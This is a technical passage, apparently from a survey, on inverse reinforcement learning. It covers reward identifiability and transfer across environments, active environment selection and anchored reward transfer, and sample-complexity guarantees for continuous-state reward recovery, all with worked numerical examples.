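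We can ask how far apart two rewards in the feasible set can be, even though we cannot compute their distance to the unknown true reward. Skalse and Abate find that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, every group of indistinguishable rewards contains pairs at the maximum distance of 1. The same is true after a change in the discount factor, unless actions do not affect the next state.

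These results depend on allowing rewards of any size. In the examples above, a change of 0.01 mattered because the feasible set included rewards in the hundreds or thousands. If the observer can rule out such rewards, small changes matter much less.

### How different the training environments must be

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study transfer with bounded rewards r(s,a) and noisily rational demonstrators. They define the loss in a new environment as the best value obtainable there minus the value of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Both values use the true reward and include the entropy bonus. A learned reward is *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if its loss is at most ε in each of them.

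Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two training environments can pass Rolland and colleagues' rank test and still be too similar when the observer has only finitely many demonstrations. In their example, the demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for each step in a good state and 0 for each step in a bad one, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

In one training environment, every action leads to the bad state 75% of the time. In the other, every action leads there 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state does so slightly more often, say 26%. This pair passes the rank test. But the demonstrator has almost no control over what happens, so it chooses almost at random, and the opposite reward, −1 for each step in the good state, fits almost as well. The demonstrator would take the exceptional action 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the opposite reward. Distinguishing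 the two rewards by two standard errors would take about 50,000 choices in the bad state.

Suppose a third environment lets an agent in the good state stay or leave. An agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, and one with the opposite reward stays 36% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with an angle. The shaping bonuses of an environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards, and the subspaces of any two environments have the constant rewards in common. Setting these aside, the *second principal angle* θ₂ is the smallest angle between a shaping bonus of one environment and a shaping bonus of the other. It is zero exactly when the rank test fails. If both observed policies are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then its loss under any transition probabilities is at most

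C ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2),

where C depends on the size of the environment, the discount factor, the amount of noise and the range of possible rewards.

The proof is geometric. A policy that is nearly optimal in one environment confines the learned reward to a narrow band around the true reward and its shaped versions. The overlap between two bands is small when they cross at a wide angle and becomes long and thin as they approach parallel. Its length grows as 1/sin(θ₂/2), and the loss grows with the square of that length.

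We can compute the angle in the two-state example if the observer watches the same demonstrator in both the original environment and a second one where "move" sometimes fails.

| How often "move" fails | θ₂ | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12° | 988,000 |
| 10% | 1.2° | 8,800 |
| 50% | 8.1° | 199 |
| 100% | 26.6° | 19 |

All four pairs pass the rank test, but the guarantee is about 50,000 times weaker for the first than for the last.

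The constant C can also be very large. With H = 1/(1 − γ), n states and k actions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give

C = 2H²D n k^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) / (ν²λ),

where R is the largest possible absolute reward, D the greatest distance between two possible rewards and ν the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. In the two-state example, with rewards no larger than 1.386 and a random starting state, C is about 5.8 million. Even when "move" always fails in the second environment, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would require ε̂ to be about one billionth. The number of demonstrations their algorithm needs grows as 1/ε̂², which puts this guarantee out of reach.

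They acknowledge that the constants are large and point out that the result covers the worst case and gives only a sufficient condition. A different form of noise, based on Tsallis entropy, removes the exponential dependence on H. In simulations, they learned a reward from two experts on a grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They then tested it under a south wind, and without wind but with the actions relabelled. As the theory predicts, stronger training winds gave larger angles and better transfer.

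A reward learned from one demonstrator can also transfer, but only to similar environments. The loss is then at most

(2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max },

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and η and σ are constants that depend on the form of the noise and the range of rewards. Small changes in the transition probabilities produce small angles, so for bounded rewards they cause small losses. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, whose unbounded rewards correspond to an infinite D. In the two-state example, sin²θ_max is 0.000004 if "move" begins to fail 1% of the time and 0.2 if it fails completely. A breakdown that would be very informative to observe is therefore also hard to predict from the old behaviour.

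### Choosing where to observe

If the observer can choose among several environments, it makes sense to collect demonstrations where they are most informative. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this, with a guarantee. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then always chooses the environment whose demonstrations would add the most new information.

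They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that λ is known. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss across the available environments falls as 1/(nm), apart from logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the number of available environments, although the initial phase takes longer when there are more. This rate holds if the initial phase takes at most half the rounds and m is not too large.

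In an environment outside the available set, the loss has an additional term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. This term measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. For example, the loss includes this term when "move" breaks and someone has watched the two-state demonstrator only while "move" worked.

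Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, either from a set of 10 training environments or from one of them. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, both for training sets whose environments differed from one another by similar amounts and for sets where the differences were uneven.

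| Learner | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Initial cycle, then active choice | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

The usual argument for inferring a reward instead of copying the demonstrator's policy is that the reward transfers better. In these tests, it did so only when the observer had seen the demonstrator in several environments, and it transferred worse when there was a single training environment. Active choice made little difference when the training environments were evenly spread, but it reduced the loss by about a third when they were not.

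In a second test, the demonstrator navigated mazes with up to three rewarded goals. The method often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. When such a maze is otherwise open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

### Transferring a reward fixed by an anchor

Often the observer has demonstrations from only one environment and has to fix the reward with an anchor. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the statistical errors that arise when this anchored reward is used elsewhere. The data are demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary transitions, without rewards, from a target environment. The two environments may differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors and amounts of noise.

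The obvious procedure is to estimate the anchored reward from the source data, then treat it as known and compute action values in the target. Any error in solving the source equations enters the target equations as an error in the reward. Hao and colleagues propose solving both sets of equations together as a minimax problem. One class of functions represents the candidate action values, and a second is used to detect where those candidates violate the Bellman equations. The two procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, but with limited data the joint solution cancels the leading effect of errors in solving the source equations. It does not cancel the effect of errors in the estimated source transitions.

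Their guarantee for the joint method requires three main conditions:

- The candidate functions include the true ones, and all of them are bounded.
- The target data cover the states and actions that the best target policy would reach.
- The source data cover those states and actions too, as well as the ones that matter for the anchor.

With n₁ source transitions and n₂ target transitions, the mean squared error of the target action values is then at most of order 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the policy's loss is proportional to the square root of this error, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The bound is also weaker when the discount factor is close to 1, when the target policy has little noise, or when the best policy takes some actions very rarely.

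Hao and colleagues compared the methods in a sepsis treatment simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations, using "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the joint method reduced the mean squared error of the target action values from 5.41 to 3.17, but the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

The guarantee covers the anchored reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's actual reward. Hao and colleagues state that they do not resolve the ambiguity and study only what happens after someone has chosen an anchor. In the two-state example, suppose the anchor sets the reward for staying to 0. With unlimited data from before and after the breakdown, both methods predict that an agent in L will choose "move" 94% of the time. If the demonstrator actually gets 2.77 for being in R, the correct figure is 50%.

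### Planning for the worst reward that fits

A designer can look for a decision that is acceptable under all the rewards that fit, instead of transferring just one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop a framework for measuring how much an application loses because the reward is only partially identifiable. They choose the output with the best worst-case performance over this feasible set of rewards. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, does this for judging which of two policies is better, and they prove bounds on the number of samples and computational steps it needs.

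This approach is useful only if the feasible set is not too large. After the breakdown in the two-state example, "move" is better than "stay" in L by 1.386 − 0.5d. If d could be any number, either action could be better by any amount. If the designer has good reason to believe d lies between −2 and 2, the advantage of "move" is between 0.386 and 2.386, so "move" is better under every remaining reward. If d could be as large as 4, "stay" might be better by as much as 0.614, and the designer would need more evidence to know which action the demonstrator would prefer.

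## Basis expansions and Lipschitz bounds on a continuous state space

Most of the results so far assume a finite list of states, but a car's speed or a room's temperature can take any value in an interval. The reward then has infinitely many unknown values, and Ng and Russell's condition for an optimal policy becomes infinitely many inequalities, which no computer can check one at a time. Any recorded demonstration also visits only finitely many states, so it leaves almost all of the state space unvisited.

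Every method needs an assumption that connects the states it checks to their neighbours. This is true even if we divide the interval into cells, because treating all the states in a cell alike makes sense only if little changes within it. A *basis expansion* writes a function as a weighted sum of fixed functions, so the unknowns are the weights. A *Lipschitz constant* is an upper bound on how fast a function can change per unit of distance between states, so checking the function at one state also limits its values at nearby states.

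The ambiguity in the reward remains in continuous state spaces and grows slightly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, noisily rational behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on sets of probability zero. For example, if the temperature has probability zero of being exactly 20.3 degrees, a reward of minus one million at that value has no effect on behaviour.

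### A value function with three coefficients

The linear-quadratic model of Cao and colleagues, in which one policy leaves three of the six coefficients of a quadratic reward free, uses a very small basis for the value function: 1, s and s². The next state is

s′ = μ₀ + μ_s s + μ_a a + (σ₀ + σ_s s + σ_a a) z,

where z is a standard normal random number and the μs and σs are known constants.

We can illustrate this with a thermostat. Let s be the deviation from a target temperature, a the adjustment, and s′ = s + a + z. The discount factor is 0.5 and λ = 1. Suppose the demonstrator corrects half the deviation on average, with a variance of 0.25. The logarithm of the policy, which is now a probability density, is then

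log π(a|s) = −2(a + s/2)² + constant.

Write the value function as V(s) = b₂s² + b₁s + b₀. Its average over next states is b₂[(s + a)² + 1] + b₁(s + a) + b₀, which is again quadratic. Putting both into the formula for the rewards that fit a noisily rational policy gives

r(s,a) = (0.5b₂ − 0.5)s² − (b₂ + 2)sa − (0.5b₂ + 2)a² + 0.5b₁s − 0.5b₁a + constant.

The policy gives a slope of −0.5, an intercept of 0 and a variance of 0.25, which leaves b₂, b₁ and b₀ free. Restricting V to quadratics reduces the number of free parameters from infinitely many to three, because V could otherwise be almost any function.

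The table gives three of the rewards that fit, with b₁ = 0 and the constant left out. The last column is the average correction each reward predicts from a less patient demonstrator.

| b₂ | Reward | Correction at γ = 0.5 | Correction at γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.5s² − a² | 50% | 31% |
| 0 | −2(a + s/2)² | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5s² − 4sa − 3a² | 50% | 60% |

With b₂ = −2, the demonstrator dislikes both deviations and adjustments. With b₂ = 0, it cares only about following the rule of correcting half the deviation. With b₂ = 2, a demonstrator that makes no adjustment gets more reward the further the temperature is from the target.

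Some values of b₂ allow an infinite total reward. At b₂ = −6, for example, the reward for a² is positive, so a demonstrator could increase the total without limit by making ever larger swings. Cao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the best total reward is finite.

### Two discount factors in the quadratic case

The last column of the table suggests how to find b₂: watch the same demonstrator at a second discount factor. Think of the coefficients of s², sa and a² as a point in three-dimensional space. The rewards that fit one policy form a line in that space, because increasing b₂ always moves the point in the same direction,

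(1 − γ(μ_s² + σ_s²), −2γ(μ_sμ_a + σ_sσ_a), −γ(μ_a² + σ_a²)).

For the thermostat, this direction is (0.5, −1, −0.5) at γ = 0.5 and (0.75, −0.5, −0.25) at γ = 0.25. If the less patient demonstrator corrects 31% of the deviation, with a variance of 0.344, the two lines cross only at (−1.5, 0, −1), the reward −1.5s² − a².

Likewise, increasing b₁ moves the coefficients of s and a along the direction (1 − γμ_s, −γμ_a). (Cao and colleagues print γμ_s + 1 where their algebra gives γμ_s − 1, but this sign error doesn't affect the result.) Two demonstrators with a common quadratic reward identify it up to a constant if and only if neither pair of lines is parallel. The theorem covers differences in dynamics as well as in discount factor.

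Changing only the discount factor is enough, as long as μ_a is not zero. If μ_a is zero, the action can change how variable the next temperature is but not its average. Whether the demonstrator likes warmth then does not affect its choices, so the coefficient of s stays unknown at every discount factor.

Assuming a state-only reward also settles the matter, when such a reward exists. Cao and colleagues show that one can explain the policy only if its slope equals

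−(μ_sμ_a + σ_sσ_a)/(μ_a² + σ_a²).

For the thermostat this is −1, because a demonstrator with no penalty for adjustments would aim to cancel the whole deviation. If a demonstrator has a quadratic reward and corrects only half the deviation, that reward must also depend on the action.

### Expanding the transitions

Quadratics are convenient here because averaging a quadratic function of the next state gives a quadratic function of the current state. Few environments have such a small set of functions that is closed under this averaging. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) therefore allows an infinite basis and requires only that the transition probabilities can be expanded in it.

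They return to the exact optimiser and a state-only reward R(s). The state lies between −1 and 1, there are finitely many actions, and the observer knows the policy. Their algorithm estimates the transitions from samples, but the reasoning is easier to follow when the observer knows them exactly.

The basis functions φ₁, φ₂, … are *orthonormal*, which means that the integral of φ_i(s)φ_j(s) from −1 to 1 is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Suitably scaled Legendre polynomials are one example. Another is the trigonometric basis 1/√2, sin πs, cos πs, sin 2πs, cos 2πs and so on. (Dexter and colleagues write its constant function as 1, which needs scaling to 1/√2.)

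The central assumption is that for every action a, the density of the next state has the form

T(s′|s,a) = Σ_i Σ_j φ_i(s′) Z_ij φ_j(s) = φ(s′)ᵀ Z^(a) φ(s).

Here φ(s) is the column of all the basis functions evaluated at s, the superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and Z^(a) is an infinite matrix of coefficients. Z^(a) plays the role of a transition matrix, but its entries are not probabilities and can be negative. Because the basis functions are orthonormal, entry i of Z^(a)φ(s) is the average of φ_i(s′) over the next states s′ reached by taking action a in state s.

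An environment with two actions shows how this works. Its transition densities are

a1: T(s′|s) = 0.5 + 0.1 sin πs′ + 0.4 cos πs cos πs′

a2: T(s′|s) = 0.5 − 0.1 sin πs′.

Since sin πs′ is positive to the right of 0, action a1 nudges the state to the right and a2 nudges it to the left. And since cos πs′ is positive between −0.5 and 0.5, a1 also tends to keep a state in the middle if it is already there, and near the ends if it is there. The first three trigonometric functions are enough for both densities:

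Z^(a1) = [1 0 0; 0.141 0 0; 0 0 0.4]

Z^(a2) = [1 0 0; −0.141 0 0; 0 0 0].

The entry 0.141 is 0.1√2, where the √2 compensates for the scaling of the constant function.

To look further ahead, we multiply the matrices. If the demonstrator takes action a and then b, the density of the state two steps later is the integral over s₁ of

[φ(s₂)ᵀ Z^(b) φ(s₁)] [φ(s₁)ᵀ Z^(a) φ(s₀)].

Only the middle factors φ(s₁)φ(s₁)ᵀ depend on s₁, and they integrate to the identity matrix because the basis functions are orthonormal. This leaves φ(s₂)ᵀ Z^(b) Z^(a) φ(s₀). By the same argument, the density after any sequence of actions is a combination of basis functions. The proof, in the supplement to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, requires the coefficients to be absolutely summable in order to swap the infinite sum and the integral.

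### Projecting the reward

The reward need not have an expansion of its own. Dexter and colleagues replace it with its *projection* on the basis,

R′(s) = Σ_k α_k φ_k(s), where α_k is the integral of φ_k(s)R(s) from −1 to 1.

According to their Proposition 1, a policy that is optimal under some reward is also optimal under a reward that is a combination of the basis functions.

The projection removes h = R − R′. By construction, the integral of h times any basis function is zero. The density of every future state is a combination of basis functions, so the average of h at every future step is zero, whatever the demonstrator does. The two rewards can differ at the starting state, but the demonstrator receives that reward before its action has any effect, so the comparison between policies stays the same.

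In the two-action environment, a reward that is 1 to the right of 0 and −1 to the left has the projection (4/π) sin πs, or about 1.273 sin πs, on the first three functions. At s = 0.01, the reward is 1 and its projection is 0.04. But both give an average reward of 0.127 at the next step after a1 and −0.127 after a2, so the demonstrator's choices in this environment cannot show whether its reward jumps at 0 or rises gradually.

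Proposition 1 therefore helps an observer who wants some reward that explains the behaviour, but it is discouraging for one who wants the demonstrator's own reward. Adding 1,000 sin 2πs to any reward here would not change the optimal behaviour, because neither action affects the average of sin 2πs′. This is another case of potential shaping. The average of h at the next state is zero, so a potential of −h gives an average bonus of exactly h(s). With more basis functions, the observer could write down a reward containing sin 2πs but would still have no evidence about its weight.

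### The condition for optimality

Dexter and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes the same action, a1, in every state. The value function of this policy is the discounted sum of the average rewards at each step:

V(s) = αᵀφ(s) + γαᵀZ^(a1)φ(s) + γ²αᵀ(Z^(a1))²φ(s) + …

So V is a combination of the same basis functions. This follows from expanding the transitions and projecting the reward, without a separate assumption about V. The sum converges if, for example, the absolute values in every row of Z^(a1) add up to at most some number below 1/γ.

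Now compare a1 with taking another action a once and a1 from then on. The immediate rewards cancel because they depend only on the state, which leaves

Q(s,a1) − Q(s,a) = γ αᵀF^(a)φ(s),

where F^(a) = [I + γZ^(a1) + γ²(Z^(a1))² + …](Z^(a1) − Z^(a)).

By Lemma 2, the policy is strictly optimal exactly when αᵀF^(a)φ(s) > 0 for every state s and every action a other than a1. The gap in Q also includes a positive factor γ, which Dexter and colleagues leave out of the condition because it doesn't affect the sign. The matrices appear in the opposite order from Ng and Russell's condition because Z^(a) acts on a column of functions of the current state. Transposing the expression restores Ng and Russell's order.

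In the two-action environment with γ = 0.5,

F^(a2) = [0 0 0; 0.283 0 0; 0 0 0.5].

The last entry is 0.4/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5, because a1 makes the benefit of being in the middle persist. For a reward of x sin πs + y cos πs plus any constant, the condition becomes

0.2x + 0.5y cos πs > 0 for every s between −1 and 1.

Since cos πs takes every value from −1 to 1, this holds exactly when x > 2.5|y|. A reward for being on the right (y = 0, x > 0) therefore explains why the demonstrator always takes a1, but a reward for being in the middle (x = 0, y > 0) does not. Near the ends, a1 tends to keep the state where it is, so a demonstrator who wanted the middle would take a2 there.

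### What has to be smooth

Here we could find the minimum over s by hand, but that is much harder with hundreds of basis functions. Dexter and colleagues note that bounds computed from the coefficients alone are generally too loose, and that tighter ones take a lot of computation. They instead evaluate the condition at finitely many states and use a Lipschitz bound for the states in between.

The bound applies to the gap in value between actions. It requires that for every state and every action other than a1, no entry of F^(a)φ′(s) exceeds ρ in absolute value, where φ′ is the column of derivatives of the basis functions. If the absolute values of the reward coefficients α_k sum to 1, αᵀF^(a)φ(s) changes by at most ρ per unit of distance.

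This does not require the demonstrator's reward to be smooth. The reward that jumps from −1 to 1 at s = 0 has no Lipschitz constant, and neither does its value function, but the gap between the two actions is smooth because it depends on averages over next states.

Whether a finite ρ exists depends on the transitions and on the basis. In the trigonometric basis, differentiating the jth function multiplies its size by up to πj/2. If the entries of Z^(a) shrink as quickly as 1/(i³j³), the differentiated terms still shrink as 1/j² and their sum is finite. Very smooth densities have coefficients that shrink this fast, but only if they also match at the two ends of the interval, since every function in this basis takes the same value at −1 and 1. The trigonometric basis therefore suits a periodic state, such as a compass direction, better than a position on a road. Legendre polynomials do not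 require the ends to match.

### β-separability

Knowing how fast the gap can change is useful only if we also know how large it can be. An environment and policy are *β-separable* if some reward whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to 1 satisfies

αᵀF^(a)φ(s) ≥ β > 0 for every state s and every action a other than a1.

Dexter and colleagues adapted this definition from the finite-state version by Komanduru and Honorio, who also limit the total size of the reward. In the two-action environment, the reward sin πs achieves the largest possible β, 0.2. The corresponding gap in Q is γβ = 0.1.

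The definition requires only that some reward achieve the margin, and the demonstrator's own reward may have a much smaller one. Suppose that reward is 2.6 sin πs + cos πs. Near the ends of the interval, its margin is only 0.2 × 2.6 − 0.5 = 0.02, or less than 0.006 after dividing by the total coefficient size of 3.6. The environment is still 0.2-separable, because sin πs explains the same behaviour with a margin of at least 0.2.

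Dexter and colleagues argue that separability does not restrict their method, because any strictly optimal policy is β-separable for some positive β. They reason that a smooth gap that is positive everywhere on a closed interval has a positive minimum. But requiring the same action to be strictly optimal everywhere is itself a strong restriction.

Suppose a driver steers right when left of the centre line and left when right of it. If both actions have smooth effects, the gap between their values changes smoothly with position. The gap has opposite signs on the two sides of the line, so it must be zero where the driver switches. No reward can then give the driver's action a positive margin in every state, and β would have to be zero.

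With finitely many states, we can label the driver's choice a1 in every state without loss of generality. On a continuous state space, this relabelling makes the transition density of a1 discontinuous at the centre line, so it cannot be written as a sum of continuous basis functions with absolutely summable coefficients. The assumption that the demonstrator always takes a1 is therefore a restriction here.

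### Checking finitely many states

With β and ρ in hand, a finite check can establish optimality everywhere. The argument for exact transitions goes as follows.

1. Choose a finite set of checkpoints so that every state lies within a distance c of one of them.
2. Among all rewards for which αᵀF^(a)φ(s) is at least 1 at every checkpoint and for every action a other than a1, pick the one whose coefficients have the smallest total absolute value.
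3. The reward that achieves the margin β would achieve a margin of 1 if we divided it by β. It would then pass every check with a total coefficient size of 1/β. The reward picked in step 2 is the smallest that passes, so its size is at most 1/β.
4. For a reward of that size, αᵀF^(a)φ(s) changes by at most ρ/β per unit of distance. It is at least 1 at the nearest checkpoint, so it is at least 1 − cρ/β at any state in between.

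This lower bound is positive exactly when β > cρ, and the policy is then strictly optimal under the chosen reward at every state, including unchecked ones. The argument requires choosing the smallest reward, because a very large one could satisfy the optimality condition at every checked state and still violate it between them.

In the two-action environment, the only nonzero entry of F^(a2)φ′(s) is −0.5π sin πs, so ρ = 0.5π ≈ 1.571. With β = 0.2, the condition requires c < 0.127. Ten checkpoints at ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9 put every state within 0.1 of a checkpoint, so the value is at least 1 − 0.1 × 1.571/0.2 = 0.215 everywhere.

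The table compares this with two coarser sets of checkpoints. Its last column gives the true minimum of αᵀF^(a2)φ(s) over the whole interval.

| Checkpoints | c | Is β > cρ? | Smallest reward that passes | Minimum over all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no | 2 cos πs | −1 |
| ±0.5 | 0.5 | no | 5 sin πs | 1 |
| ±0.1, ±0.3, … ±0.9 | 0.1 | yes | 5 sin πs | 1 |

With a single checkpoint at 0, the method selects a reward for being in the middle. This is the smallest reward that makes a1 better by the required margin at that state, but it makes a2 the better action wherever |s| > 0.5. Two checkpoints at ±0.5 already give a correct answer, because the cosine is zero there and only the sine term can meet the margin. The theorem does not guarantee this result, since its condition β > cρ is sufficient but not necessary and here requires more checkpoints than the problem needs.

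An observer rarely knows β in advance, but one who knows the transitions and has computed a reward can use the reward's size in place of 1/β, since αᵀF^(a)φ(s) is at least 1 − cρ × size everywhere. For the ten checkpoints the size is 5, which again gives 0.215. For the single checkpoint the size is 2 and the bound is −2.14, so the observer would know that the check had not established anything and could add more points. If the policy is β-separable, a fine enough set of checkpoints will always make the bound positive. The number of checkpoints needed grows in proportion to ρ/β, so with the same ρ but a β of 0.02, the observer would need at least 79.

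A positive bound certifies only that the reward explains the behaviour. In this environment, the method returns 5 sin πs whether the demonstrator cares only about being on the right or also mildly prefers the middle or the ends, because the demonstrator always takes a1 in all three cases.

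## A linear program with a guarantee, and what the guarantee covers

The checkpoint argument assumed that the transition densities are known exactly. Dexter and colleagues estimate them from samples and prove when the resulting reward still explains the policy in the true environment.

### The two algorithms

The first algorithm estimates the coefficient matrix Z^(a) of a single action a. The observer chooses the number of samples n and the number of basis functions k. (From here on, k counts basis functions and |A| is the number of actions.)

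1. Draw n states s₁, …, s_n independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.
2. Take action a once in each of them and record the next states s′₁, …, s′_n.
3. For all i and j up to k, compute Ẑ_ij = (2/n) Σ_r φ_i(s′_r) φ_j(s_r). Set every other entry to zero.

The starting states have density 1/2, so the expected value of φ_i(s′)φ_j(s) is half the double integral of φ_i(s′)φ_j(s)T(s′|s,a). Because the basis is orthonormal, that integral equals Z_ij, the coefficient of φ_i(s′)φ_j(s) in the expansion of T. The factor of 2 in step 3 cancels the 1/2.

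The second algorithm computes the reward:

1. Run the first algorithm for every action.
2. For every action a other than a1, compute F̂^(a) = [I + γẐ^(a1) + γ²(Ẑ^(a1))² + …](Ẑ^(a1) − Ẑ^(a)).
3. Choose 2/c checkpoints, rounded up, so that every state lies within c of one of them.
4. Find the coefficients α with the smallest total absolute value for which αᵀF̂^(a)φ(s) ≥ 1 at every checkpoint s and for every action a other than a1.
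5. Return the reward Σ_i α_i φ_i(s).

Step 4 is a linear program, and a small one. With three actions and c = 0.05, it has 40 checkpoints and 80 constraints.

The observer already knows the policy and needs the n samples, which are not demonstrations, only to learn the transitions. Collecting these samples requires a simulator or some other way to start the system in any state and try any action. Recordings of the demonstrator would not be enough, because it always takes a1.

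### Following the error

Dexter and colleagues measure errors by the norm ‖Z‖, the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix.

Their Theorem 3 covers the first algorithm. Suppose the coefficients that it sets to zero have norm at most ε. If

n ≥ (8k²/ε²) log(2k²/δ),

then ‖Ẑ − Z‖ ≤ 2ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent bounded quantities lies far from its mean. For one coefficient, the chance of an error of ε/k or more is at most 2 exp(−nε²/(8k²)), and summing over all k² coefficients gives at most δ. Otherwise, the k estimated entries in a row are off by at most ε in total, and the omitted entries contribute at most another ε.

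This calculation assumes that the products φ_i(s′)φ_j(s) lie between −1 and 1. That holds for the trigonometric basis but not for scaled Legendre polynomials, which are largest at the ends of the interval. With the first five of these polynomials, a product can reach 4.5, which raises the required n by a factor of about 20.

Errors in Z accumulate in F, because F contains every power of Z^(a1). If Z and Ẑ have norms of at most Δ and differ by at most e, their powers of order r + 1 differ by at most (r + 1)eΔ^r. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives Lemma 4. If Δ < 1/γ, then

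‖F̂ − F‖ ≤ 2e/(1 − γΔ)².

Lemma 5 gives the error in F that the linear program can tolerate. It extends the earlier checkpoint argument to the case where F̂ is off by at most η:

1. Take the reward that achieves the margin β and divide it by β − η. It passes every check even with the estimated F̂, so the program's solution has a total coefficient size of at most 1/(β − η).
2. For a reward of that size, the estimation error changes the value at a checkpoint by at most η/(β − η). Moving from the checkpoint to the farthest state it covers changes the value by at most cρ/(β − η).
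3. At every state, therefore, the true αᵀF^(a)φ(s) is at least 1 − (η + cρ)/(β − η). This is positive exactly when η < (β − cρ)/2.

Theorem 6 combines these steps. It requires a β-separable problem, checkpoints close enough together that β > cρ, and three further conditions for every action and state:

- (i) No entry of F^(a)φ′(s) reaches ρ in absolute value.
- (ii) ‖Z^(a)‖ ≤ Δ < 1/(2γ).
- (iii) The omitted coefficients have norm at most (β − cρ)(½ − γΔ)²/8.

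The number of samples for each action must be at least

n ≥ max{ 32, 512/[(β − cρ)²(½ − γΔ)⁴] } × k² log(2k²|A|/δ).

The policy is then strictly optimal under the returned reward, in the true environment, with probability at least 1 − δ.

To see what this demands, take γ = 0.3, Δ = 1, β − cρ = 0.02, k = 5, three actions and δ = 0.05. Working back from the linear program gives the largest error allowed at each stage:

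| Stage | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|
| F̂, for the linear program to succeed | 0.01 |
| Ẑ, to achieve that error in F̂ | 0.0002 |
| Share of the error in Ẑ from omitted coefficients | 0.0001 |
| Share of the error in Ẑ from sampling | 0.0001 |

A sampling error of 0.0001 requires about 1.6 × 10¹¹ samples per action by Theorem 3 (8 × 25/0.0001² × log 3000). Halving β − cρ would quadruple this number, and raising γ from 0.3 to 0.4 would multiply it by 16.

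### A much easier problem

The two-action environment from the previous section needs far fewer samples. There, action a1 nudges the state to the right and a2 nudges it to the left. With γ lowered from 0.5 to 0.3, β is still 0.2 and ρ is about 1.43. Three basis functions describe the transitions exactly, so there is no truncation error. For δ = 0.05, Theorem 6 gives:

| Spacing c | Constraints | Samples per action |
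|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 5.8 billion |
| 0.01 | 200 | 550 million |

A linear program with 200 constraints is trivial to solve, so extra checkpoints are a cheap way to save samples.

The bound is still very conservative. With 10,000 samples per action, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.01. By a rough calculation, the error in F̂ then almost always stays below 0.093, the limit in Lemma 5 when c = 0.01. The theorem requires about 55,000 times as many samples.

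### The finite-state result behind it

The method adapts one that Komanduru and Honorio developed for finitely many states. Their linear program also looks for the smallest reward that gives the demonstrated action a margin of at least 1, but it can check every state directly.

Komanduru and Honorio treat each comparison between the demonstrated action and an alternative as a point in space, whose coordinates are the corresponding row of (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1). Some reward strictly explains the policy if a plane through the origin has all the points on one side. Such a plane exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If the origin lies on the boundary, the policy can be optimal but never strictly so, and the slightest estimation error can change the answer, so no finite number of samples guarantees success.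 If the origin lies inside, only constant rewards explain the policy. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no non-zero reward does, which overlooks that constant rewards explain every policy.

Their guarantee for N states requires

m ≥ (64/(pβ²)) × [((N − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4N|A|/δ)

samples, where p is the smallest probability of reaching any given state from the starting state in one step. With 5 states, three actions, β = 0.02, γ = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and p at its largest possible value of 0.2, this is about 114 million. At γ = 0.9 it is about 1.2 trillion.

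Unlike Theorem 6, this result covers every discount factor below 1. Each row of a transition matrix and of its estimate sums to 1, so neither matrix can grow when multiplied by itself. In a matrix of basis coefficients, the absolute values in a row can add up to more than 1.

Dexter and colleagues point out that their sample size grows roughly as the square of k, just as the finite-state sample size grows roughly as the square of N. This comparison requires cρ to stay well below β. The published version of Komanduru and Honorio's paper improves the finite-state rate from N² log(N|A|) to d² log(N|A|) when each action can lead from any state to at most d others.

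Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that any algorithm needs at least on the order of N log N samples, roughly a factor of N fewer than the original guarantee requires. They construct a large family of environments that differ only slightly in what the second action does. Each has a reward that explains the demonstrated policy there but in no other member of the family, so an algorithm needs enough samples to tell the environments apart.

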